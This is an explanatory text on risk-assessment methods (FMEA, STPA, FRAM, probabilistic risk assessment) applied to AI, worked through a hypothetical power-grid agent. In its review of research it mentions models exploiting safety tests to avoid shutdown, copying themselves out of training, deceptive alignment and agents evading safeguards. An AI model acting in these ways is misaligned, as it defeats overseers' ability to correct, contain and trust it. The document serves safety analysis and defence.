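An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches at each control, depending on whether the control works. In the grid agent's tree, the triggering event is a dangerous order, which occurs ten times a year. On average, the interlock blocks 9.5 of these orders and passes 0.5. The operator then rejects 0.45 and releases 0.05. The team can extend the tree past the outage by adding branches for whether the hospital's generator starts and whether engineers restore power within an hour.

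The final figure matches the fault tree's, but the intermediate numbers are useful. A dangerous order reaches the operator only about once every two years, among some 20,000 safe ones. The company would need decades of experience to confirm that operators miss 1 in 10 dangerous orders, and operators who see them so rarely may well miss more than that.

Engineers often use the two trees together. The event tree sets out the sequence of controls, and a separate fault tree shows how each control could fail.

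A bow-tie diagram puts both on one page, with the unwanted event as the knot in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team places preventive controls between the causes and the knot, and reactive controls between the knot and the consequences. For the grid agent, the knot could be "the breakers carry out a dangerous order". The interlock and the operator would then go on the left, and backup generators and the plan for restoring power on the right.

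Some teams add "escalation factors", conditions that weaken a control, such as a generator going untested for a year. The diagram makes gaps easy to see, because a cause with no control has an unbroken line to the knot. Koessler and Schuett warn that the diagram may only record what the team already knows. A company may also have to keep it secret, since an attacker could use it to find weak points.

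### Attempts to use the techniques on AI

Researchers tried several of these techniques on AI before today's frontier models. According to Koessler and Schuett, Zendel and colleagues applied HAZOP to AI risks in 2015, in work on computer vision. Barrett and Baum used fault trees and event trees in 2017 to study how a superintelligent system might take over, and Raji and colleagues adapted FMEA in 2020.

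Koessler and Schuett's own review in 2023 was broader. They started from an international standard on risk assessment and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They selected ten for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at many different cognitive tasks. The ten included fishbone and bow-tie diagrams. They left out HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and event trees because they regarded these as traditional hardware techniques that might be too simple for catastrophic risks with many interacting causes.

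The review suggests uses for the selected techniques but does not test them on a real system. In one fishbone example, the problem at the head is a model exploiting a safety test to avoid being shut down. One bone is the test procedure, which raises the question of whether anyone is watching when researchers change shifts. Another example uses a bow-tie diagram to analyse a model copying itself during or just after training. Preventive controls include isolating the computers from outside networks, and reactive controls include software that searches for copies.

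Koessler and Schuett make several points that weaken the case for leaving out the other techniques. They acknowledge that a bow tie can contain a fault tree and an event tree, and that a fishbone diagram is arguably a special type of fault tree. They also advise companies to reconsider the hardware techniques if AI systems become part of critical infrastructure, as the grid agent would.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, adapted several techniques that the earlier review had left out. Their event tree begins with the release of a model that can write very convincing phishing messages. It branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

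In Touzet and colleagues' FMEA example, the "part" is a model's alignment mechanism, such as training on people's ratings of its answers. It fails through deceptive alignment, in which the model only appears to share its developers' aims. The cause is that training rewards answers that trick the raters, and the effect is that the model takes harmful actions that nobody requested. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the probability as low and the chance of detection as extremely low. They conclude that the extreme score justifies significant spending on further analysis and controls.

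Multiplying the ratings, as FMEA usually does, might not give a catastrophic risk an extreme score. On ten-point scales, a severity of 10, a probability of 1 and a detectability of 10 give only 100, which is lower than the 144 for the grid crew's delay of a few minutes. A company that applied FMEA to catastrophic risks would therefore need a severity cut-off at least as much as a hospital does.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends FMEA to AI agents. Its table covers technical faults, mistakes in the agent's planning and action cycle, conduct outside its authority, and failures of networks or governance. For "unsafe actions", the causes include ambiguous instructions, excessive permissions and no way to undo an action. The warning signs include attempts to act on something outside the task. The recommended controls include an independent check on each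 action, which the interlock provides.

Their table has no scores. That avoids the problem with multiplying them, but a company would have to decide for itself which failures to deal with first.

### Where the techniques fail

A HAZOP team has to know what should happen before it can look for deviations, but a frontier model has no single intended use. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow open-ended instructions, makes a similar objection to existing tools for automated hazard analysis. These tools typically start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", whereas the robot's behaviour depends on what the user asks for. The grid company would have the same problem if operators began asking the agent for advice on other work, because the worksheet covers only switching orders.

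FMEA needs parts that a team can examine separately, and a frontier model doesn't have them. A team can treat the whole model as one part, but "the model gives a wrong answer" is too broad a failure to suggest a specific control.

Harm can also occur when no part has failed. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician follows. Each part appears to have worked, but the technician does the wrong thing. STPA is better suited to such cases because its hazards need not come from a failed component, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains.

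Failure probabilities are less reliable when there is an adversary, because an attacker, unlike a worn relay, learns from experience. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker can use the lessons of 100 failed attempts in the next one. A calculation that treats the attempts as independent therefore underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. Similarly, an intruder who had worked out the interlock's rules could aim for dangerous orders that break none of them, and the figure of 1 miss in 20 would then no longer apply.

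### What the techniques still catch

Pan and colleagues argue that the established methods are still a usable foundation if engineers reinterpret some of the terms. Engineers might count failures per task or per use of a tool, and treat retraining or tighter permissions as a repair. They would also count unacceptable behaviour as a failure even when the result is correct. For example, they would record a failure on the worksheet if the grid agent wrote a perfect order after reading files it had no permission to open.

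This argument is most convincing for the equipment and procedures around a model. Databases, network connections, permissions and handovers have stated purposes and can fail one at a time. The causes in the grid agent's HAZOP table were a lost connection, two similar line names and an incomplete diagram. A team could find all three without knowing how the model works internally.

To analyse the model itself, a team can list its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its access allows it to do, rather than its parts, and then trace how each could lead to harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe this method, called aspect-oriented hazard analysis, which Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025. Working item by item keeps the analysis disciplined, but the team can still miss a danger that arises only when several items combine.

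In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list six failure modes for groups of AI agents. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. If the grid company added a second agent to check the first one's orders, the team would see from that entry that they should ask whether both agents ran on the same model.

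## Analysing hazards that arise between people, software and organisations

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that can find accidents in which every part works as designed, as well as those caused by broken parts. It concentrates on who or what gives commands in a system and what information they have at the time, whereas an FMEA starts from the parts and a fault tree starts from an unwanted event. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the underlying theory in the early 2000s. Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making use STPA, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a standard for it in 2025.

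The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs detected touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

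In another of their examples, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move this way, so the device disabled the rental cars during crossings, and the ferries could not unload until tow trucks came.

STPA treats such events as cases of inadequate control, in which a person, program or organisation gave a command that was wrong for the actual situation, or gave none when one was needed. In the storm scenario for the grid agent, for example, the agent, the interlock and the operator all worked correctly, but the outage database was wrong.

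In STPA, a "control action" is a command, such as "open this breaker", and a "controller" is the person or thing that gives it. "Control" in these terms does not mean a safeguard. STPA also defines "hazard" more narrowly than Guide 51 does, as a state of the whole system, so a faulty switching order is only a possible cause of an STPA hazard.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

The team first lists the losses that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Two are enough for the grid company:

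- **L-1:** Someone dies or is injured.
- **L-2:** A region loses its electricity supply.

It then lists the hazards, which are states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions:

- **H-1:** The lines in service carry more power than their rated limits. [L-1, L-2]
- **H-2:** A line is live while a crew is working on it. [L-1]

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention an individual part of the system. "The database is out of date" is a cause, and a team that starts from one cause can easily overlook others. A hazard should also be something the company can influence, such as having too few lines in service to carry the load. A storm is not a hazard in this sense because the company can't prevent it.

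The team inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that lines in service must not carry more power than their rated limits. The team adds a second constraint in case the first fails. If lines become overloaded, the company must detect it and reduce the load before they trip.

### Step 2: the map of commands and feedback

Next, the team draws a map of who can command whom and what information comes back. Those with the most authority go at the top, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The table below shows part of the grid company's map.

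| Controller | Command | Recipient | Information it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Set the rules for using the agent | Operator | Monthly outage reports |
| Operator | Release or reject an order | Breakers | Outage database |
| Interlock | Block an order | Agent's proposed order | Breaker positions |
| Agent | Propose an order | Operator, through the interlock | Outage database |

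The agent has no authority over the operator, so its proposal is, strictly speaking, information. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes of this kind rarely affect the results, because a later step also examines faulty information.

Every controller acts on a "process model", its internal picture of the system, held in a person's mind or in software as stored data. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses this idea to explain the lander's crash. The false signal changed the computer's process model from "in the air" to "on the ground", so it shut off the engines, which would have been the right command if the lander had landed.

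Drawing the map can expose a weakness before the main analysis begins. Here, the operator is supposed to check the agent's work, but both rely on the outage database to know which lines are in service.

### Step 3: the four ways a command can be unsafe

The team takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities, shown here for the operator.

| Type | Unsafe command | Hazard |
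|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not release the order to disconnect a line before a crew starts work on it | H-2 |
| Given | The operator releases an order to disconnect a line while the neighbouring line is out of service | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of sequence | The operator disconnects a line before connecting the line that will replace it | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator ends the lockout on a line while a crew is still working | H-2 |

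The last type applies only to commands with a duration, such as a lockout, which keeps a line disconnected until the operator lifts it.

Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. Disconnecting a line is routine, and it is dangerous here only because the neighbouring line is down. The entry must describe the actual state of the grid, even if the operator believes something else, because the reasons for a false belief belong to the next step.

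STPA is a worst-case method, so the team keeps an unsafe command on the list even if an existing safeguard might catch it. The second row therefore stays despite the interlock.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but this applies only to commands on the map. If the map omitted the planners who schedule maintenance, the team would never ask how the planners' decisions could be unsafe.

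### Step 4: loss scenarios

For each unsafe command, the team works out why it might happen. In the second row, the operator disconnects a line while the neighbouring line is down. The operator might believe the neighbouring line is in service because the database lists it that way. The team then has to explain why the database is wrong. It may be out of date because crews phone in storm damage, a clerk types up each report, and thirty reports are waiting on the night of the storm.

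Other explanations are possible. The database may be correct, but the operator has forty orders to read and doesn't check the database. The written procedure may not require a check of neighbouring lines. Or the manager may have told the night shift to clear the queue by morning, in which case the operator's unsafe command follows from the manager's unsafe command.

The team also looks for correct commands that have no effect. For example, a crew phones to report the fallen line and the operator cancels the order, but the cancellation arrives after the breakers have moved.

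To cover deliberate attacks, the team also asks whether an adversary could cause the same problem in each scenario. An intruder who alters the database creates the same false belief as the clerk's backlog does. Unlike threat modelling, STPA can identify both causes by starting from the same unsafe command.

The analysis then leads to a written constraint, such as this one:

> Before the operator releases an order to disconnect a line, live measurements less than five minutes old must confirm that the lines that will take over its load are in service. If the measurements are missing or contradict the database, the control-room software must withhold the order.

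The company's engineers would have to choose the time limit. The constraint is linked to the second unsafe command, and through it to H-1 and both losses, so anyone who later wants to relax the limit can see what it protects. The constraint also guards against the intruder, unless the intruder can also falsify the measurements. Telling operators to read orders more carefully would not have prevented this outage, because the information on their screens was wrong.

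### Google's experience

Google uses STPA to prevent outages in its services. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage that closely resembles the storm scenario. An automatic program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low and calculated a new quota below what the service needed.

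As a precaution, the system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. The system was therefore in a hazardous state for weeks before the reduction took effect and caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had given a lot of attention to how the program calculated quotas and much less to the information it received. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say this pattern is common in the systems they analyse.

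The best-known figures come from an earlier pilot, which Falzone and Thomas reported in *STPA at Google* (2021). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* quotes their report that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

That is a good result for a small effort, but the figure of four is a judgement made with hindsight, and it is easier to see that an analysis would have prevented an incident after the incident has happened. The pilot also concerned the reliability of online services, where engineers can compare their findings with many past outages, but developers have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

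Google's later work is better evidence that the method is practical. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, analyses of some of the company's most complex systems each took weeks of engineers' time and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) reports that Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and a related accident-investigation method to dozens of critical internal systems.

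An analysis can also be quite small. MIT's *STPA for program management* (2025) describes an analysis of a scheme for training staff to use generative AI. Two facilitators and the scheme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, and the work took about 50 hours in total.

Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that, in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the same causes and many more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so an outsider would want independent confirmation. Thomas also co-wrote the report on Google's pilot and *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), which the US Federal Aviation Administration published with a note that it was not agency policy.

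### STPA on AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to case studies of machine-learning systems with narrow purposes, tracing how particular unsafe commands could lead to losses. A narrow system is an easier test than a frontier model because the team knows what the system is for. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the method to frontier AI and concluded that it can identify causes of harm that an unstructured search may miss.

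The broadest attempt so far is by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analysed an invented but typical AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They studied the danger that people could no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They did not use fault trees or FMEA because people might lose control gradually, without a failed part or a clear triggering event.

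The analysts used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for gaps in a plan for how a system should work, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe commands in the system. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ways in which ordinary work could weaken safeguards that were adequate at the start.

### Reading safety frameworks as design documents

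Engineers normally apply STECA to a "concept of operations", an early document describing who will run a system, what they may do and how they will know what is happening. AI developers don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote their own from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and Californian and European law.

For each duty in the combined document, they asked who carries it out, what that person or system can command, and what feedback comes back. They recorded a gap, rather than guess, where the sources gave no answer. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources were fairly detailed about technical restrictions but much vaguer about who sets policy and who coordinates the work.

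Four duties had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on a model's access to sensitive internal resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The second and fourth duties are legal requirements under SB 53, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them.

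The sources describe technical restrictions, such as the list of commands an agent may run without approval, but not who writes the rules behind them. Reviewers check each change to the code separately, so a long series of reasonable exceptions could leave the agent with far more freedom than anyone intended.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the sources name someone who can expand a model's use, by authorising temporary internal deployment before a full audit is complete, but no one who can reduce it. However, Carlucci and colleagues' own table of duties gives the executive safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap is clearest for a model already in use, where the sources mention the power to pause or restrict it but don't say who holds it.

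That is still a serious gap, because people who are unsure of their authority are likely to hesitate in an emergency. The grid company could have the same problem if its manual required the agent to be suspended after two dangerous orders in a week, without specifying who should do it. At three in the morning, the operator might think only the manager could suspend the agent, while the manager assumed the operator already had.

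Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps are in published documents, and that a company may have assigned every one of these duties internally. Because they combined several companies' documents, their result also can't show that a particular company has a particular gap.

### Safeguards that no longer match the model

In the STPA part of their study, Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses and eight hazards, and focused on the hazard that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. The capability thresholds in a safety framework are meant to prevent this, but a threshold works only if someone notices that the model has crossed it and the right safeguard is ready.

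They wrote three constraints for this hazard. The safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do. If they fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or limit the model to work that the current safeguards can cover. If losses have already occurred, the company must stop the model, audit what it did, repair the harm and validate the safeguards before turning the model back on.

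Suppose the grid agent's developer replaces the underlying model. Operators had learned to check the old model's orders, which had about five steps, but the new model writes orders of thirty steps that move power around several faults at once. The interlock and the operator are still there, but nobody knows whether the operator still catches nine in ten of the dangerous orders that reach the control room. Under the second constraint, the company would limit the agent to short orders until it had tested its operators on long ones.

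Many of the study's loss scenarios are about organisations, including three that testing the model alone would not find. In one, a controller recognises the need to act, but approval takes so long that the command comes too late. In another, each controller assumes that someone else is dealing with the problem. In the third, the person who knows what the safe action is would be worse off for taking it.

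### How ordinary work can weaken safeguards

A FRAM analysis describes work as a set of activities that depend on one another. For each activity, the team can record its inputs, its outputs, the conditions it needs, the resources it uses, what regulates it and its time limits. The output of one activity may be an input or a resource for the next. The team then asks what would happen if several activities varied at once, each within its acceptable range.

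Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- **Drift in the same direction.** Exceptions to the access rules accumulate, and the review rules stay the same while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the pressure to work faster pushes all of them towards weaker safeguards.
- **A new model.** Safeguards that suited the old model may fail to suit its replacement from the first day.
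- **Saturation.** The agent writes more and more of the code, tests and documentation. If it has a systematic bias, the bias gets into the tests that are supposed to catch it.
- **Anchored review.** The reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and ends up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently. This can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

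The last pattern applies to the grid company. If every switching order came with a clear explanation of why it was safe, operators might check whether the order matched the explanation and miss a danger that the explanation left out. The company could show them the order and the state of the lines first, and the explanation only after they had made a provisional decision.

Drift would be harder for the grid company to notice. Suppose three different managers each approve one change over a year. The first raises the limit from 30 orders a shift to 40, the second lets the interlock skip one slow check during storms, and the third shortens operator training because the agent has done well. Each change might be acceptable in an FMEA of its own, but together they make a dangerous order harder to stop, because operators have less time and training and the interlock runs fewer checks.

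These patterns are hypotheses. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had to rely on published descriptions of how people are supposed to work. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is a poor guide to an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards. The team also had to drop FRAM's assumption that technology behaves consistently, because AI agents don't.

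### Judgement, probabilities and missing information

All three methods depend heavily on the judgement of analysts, who must decide which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce a different map and different hazards. Analysts using these methods write down their choices so that others can challenge them, but two teams may still disagree. For a system with severe risks, it would be worth having two teams work separately and then compare results.

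Using AI for the analysis does not remove this problem. In the STPA part of the study, a language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the team verified. These were too many to work with, so a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the model may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list.

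STPA also gives no probabilities. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. A team can rank its findings by the losses they could lead to, putting a possible death ahead of a delay, but this doesn't help it choose between two scenarios that could both cause deaths. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings because estimates made from public information would have looked more precise than they were.

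For the grid agent, the missing number matters a great deal. The earlier fault tree put the expected number of wide outages at 0.05 a year, assuming that the interlock and the operator miss dangerous orders independently. Suppose instead that one of the ten dangerous orders every two years results from an out-of-date database and always gets past both checks. If the old miss rates still apply to the other 9.5 orders a year, the expected number becomes:

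9.5 × 1/20 × 1/10 + 0.5 ≈ 0.55 a year

That is about eleven times the earlier estimate. The company can't use STPA to estimate how often the database will mislead both the agent and the operator, but STPA shows that the calculation should include this frequency. A team that relied on the fault tree alone could easily have left it out.

Access to information is a harder problem for outsiders. Carlucci and colleagues had enough public material to draw a plausible map, but they could not check whether the hazards they found occur in practice. Checking would require internal records showing, for example, how many exceptions to the rules a developer has granted and how long each has been in force.

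The grid company can observe its own operators, read its own procedures and find out who updates the database. But part of what it needs to map is inside the developer's company, where someone decides when to replace the model and whether to tell customers first. Unless the contract requires advance notice, the grid company may learn about a new model only when the orders start to look different.

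## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

A hazard analysis gives the grid company a list of ways its agent could black out a region, but no reliable estimate of how often that would happen. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often each chain of failures will occur and how much damage it will do. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the first full-scope PRA was the *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975.

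### How nuclear engineers estimate risk

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each scenario, with its likelihood and consequence, forms a triplet, and the risk is the whole list of triplets. The nuclear industry and the NRC use this as a working definition, according to the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

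People often describe risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick found this misleading because a rare disaster and a frequent small loss can come out equal, as they can with the multiplied scores in FMEA. They preferred to say "probability and consequence", and to draw a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level of severity.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the calculation for a reactor, which goes roughly as follows.

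1. Analysts choose the outcome to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core.
2. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each occurs.
3. They use event trees to trace how the plant would respond, and fault trees to find the combinations of failures that would disable each safety system.
4. They estimate how likely people are to make mistakes, given their training, their procedures and the conditions they would be working in.
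5. They multiply the frequency of each starting event by the probabilities along each path, then add up all the paths that end in the same outcome.

As an example with invented numbers, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 1,000, this path damages the core once in a million years.

A Level 1 assessment ends with damage to the core. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would escape and how quickly, and Level 3 estimates the effects on health and the economy. The uncertainty grows at each level. Engineers understand a reactor's protective systems very well, but the harm from a release also depends on conditions such as the wind. The NRC therefore wants a distribution of values for each outcome instead of a single number, and it relies on safety margins and engineering judgement as well as the calculation.

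A precise calculation can still leave out an important source of harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticised nuclear plant owners' risk assessments for considering only damage to the reactor core, although the used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. It called the results overly optimistic and complained that the NRC had set no minimum standards for the calculations.

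### Correcting the grid agent's estimate

Nuclear analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable several components at once. The grid agent's fault tree left them out. Its estimate of 0.05 wide outages a year is based on the assumption that the operator misses 1 in 10 dangerous orders, regardless of what the interlock has done.

But the operator only sees the dangerous orders that the interlock let through, and these are the hard ones, including those caused by errors in the shared outage database. The company needs to know how often operators miss these orders in particular. Suppose it puts realistic examples into training exercises and finds that operators miss 6 in 10. The expected number of wide outages is then:

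10 × 1/20 × 6/10 = 0.3 a year

That is about one outage every three years, six times the original estimate. A simple mixture of cases would produce a miss rate of 6 in 10. Suppose that five of every nine orders that get past the interlock come from database errors, which the operator never catches, and that the operator misses 1 in 10 of the other four. On average, the operator then misses 5.4 of the nine. (The STPA example gave a higher figure, 0.55 a year, because it added the database errors to the interlock's usual misses. Here, the interlock's miss rate of 1 in 20 already includes them.)

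The company also has to estimate severity. If 1 wide outage in 10 kills someone, the result is:

0.3 × 1/10 = 0.03 fatal outages a year

At that rate, the chance of at least one fatal outage in ten years is about 26%. The company's old outage records are more useful for this step than for the earlier ones, because an outage puts a patient on a ventilator in the same danger whoever wrote the order.

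If the company also estimates that one in ten fatal outages kills ten or more people, it can write a short version of Kaplan and Garrick's list. The last column gives the points on the curve.

| Scenario | Times a year | Times a year, this bad or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Wide outage, nobody dies | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Wide outage, 1 to 9 people die | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| Wide outage, 10 or more people die | 0.003 | 0.003 |

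### Estimating without a track record

The grid company could measure its operators' miss rate, but AI developers often have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick argue that this is legitimate if people distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the number of pumps that fail in 1,000 starts. They use "probability" to mean how confident someone is.

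Kaplan and Garrick use a lottery to give statements of probability a common meaning. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, everyone has the same confidence that a blind draw will produce a number no higher than 632. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow is expressing that same confidence, even though the race will happen only once. They therefore see a lack of data as a reason to use probability.

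These probabilities usually come from structured expert elicitation, which the NRC also uses. In one version, the IDEA protocol, each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts then compare their reasons and privately revise their answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree. An analyst combines the final answers mathematically.

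For the grid agent, experts might give these ranges, each with 90% confidence.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders a year | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Share the interlock misses | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 10 |
| Share of those the operator misses | 6 in 10 | 4 in 10 to 9 in 10 |
| Share of wide outages that kill | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 |

Multiplying the four worst values gives 0.54 fatal outages a year, but all four are unlikely to be at their worst together. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each quantity, giving more weight to likelier values, multiplies the four together, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, 90% of the results fall between about 0.007 and 0.14 fatal outages a year, or between one every 150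 years and one every seven. If the same optimistic engineer supplied all four estimates, the errors would tend to go in the same direction and the range would be wider.

A Bayesian network can include dependence between events in the calculation. It is a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the events it affects, and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. The grid company could draw one arrow from "the database is wrong" to "the agent proposes a dangerous order" and another to "the operator misses it". The calculation would then reflect that both problems tend to occur on the same night.

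### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

Most of the quantitative work on AI misuse comes from SaferAI. This work began with a pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They imagined a criminal group that breaks into a large company through targeted phishing, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. They asked cybersecurity experts about one step, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had already estimated that, without AI, the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

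The experts looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each. The times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. Their estimates averaged 30–35% for the models of late 2024 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

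Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers removed data from two who had misunderstood what was asked. The experts worked in two groups that saw the same material but came to different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve difficult puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that the puzzles were too neat to be strong evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems. More puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

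The full study followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of the nine involved sabotage of critical infrastructure, which is what an intruder would attempt through the grid agent. Each model has the same basic form:

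annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the annual damage would be about five times as high, because the formula multiplies them.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network or moving between machines, given success at the previous step. The team first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. It then estimated how the factors would change with models that could solve particular tasks in Cybench or in BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws. A Bayesian network linked benchmark scores to the factors, and a Monte Carlo simulation produced a distribution of annual damage. Each run took all its values from a single expert, so that a pessimistic expert's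 high estimates were used together.

Getting the estimates was the hard part. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to participate, and each had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

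With the AI models of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It rose further in a hypothetical case where AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the hypothetical case is probably more relevant now. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all nine scenarios.

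The simulated experts can be compared with human experts in only one scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts also made mistakes, including one who seems to have overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate a third of that value.

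Even the direction of a result can be misleading. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, estimated damage fell when attackers had AI. The simulated experts argued that current tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which excluded the rare, very costly attacks that had raised the average. A decision-maker who saw only the averages might conclude that AI was making these attacks less harmful.

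Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use an AI model's full abilities and that defenders do not improve, so their study provides little information about the risk that remains after a developer applies safeguards. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but think the risk models can help set priorities, such as which attack steps defenders should work on first.

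### Covering more risks with less precision

Modelling every risk in this much detail would require many experts. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) instead propose a method that covers a wide range of risks in less detail. Assessors search for hazards item by item, using the aspect-oriented analysis described earlier. For each item, they write scenarios in which the system causes harm because it is good at something or because it makes mistakes. The grid agent's faulty orders are an example of harm caused by mistakes.

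The assessors then break each scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. In a simple case, they multiply the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, the chance that someone misuses that ability if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and place the harm in one of six severity bands. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

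Bands suit rough estimates better than exact figures do, but a single band can still make an estimate look more certain than it is. On a scale with one band for each power of ten, the grid agent's estimated 0.03 fatal outages a year would fall in the band from 0.01 to 0.1. The simulated range, from 0.007 to 0.14, extends into the bands on either side.

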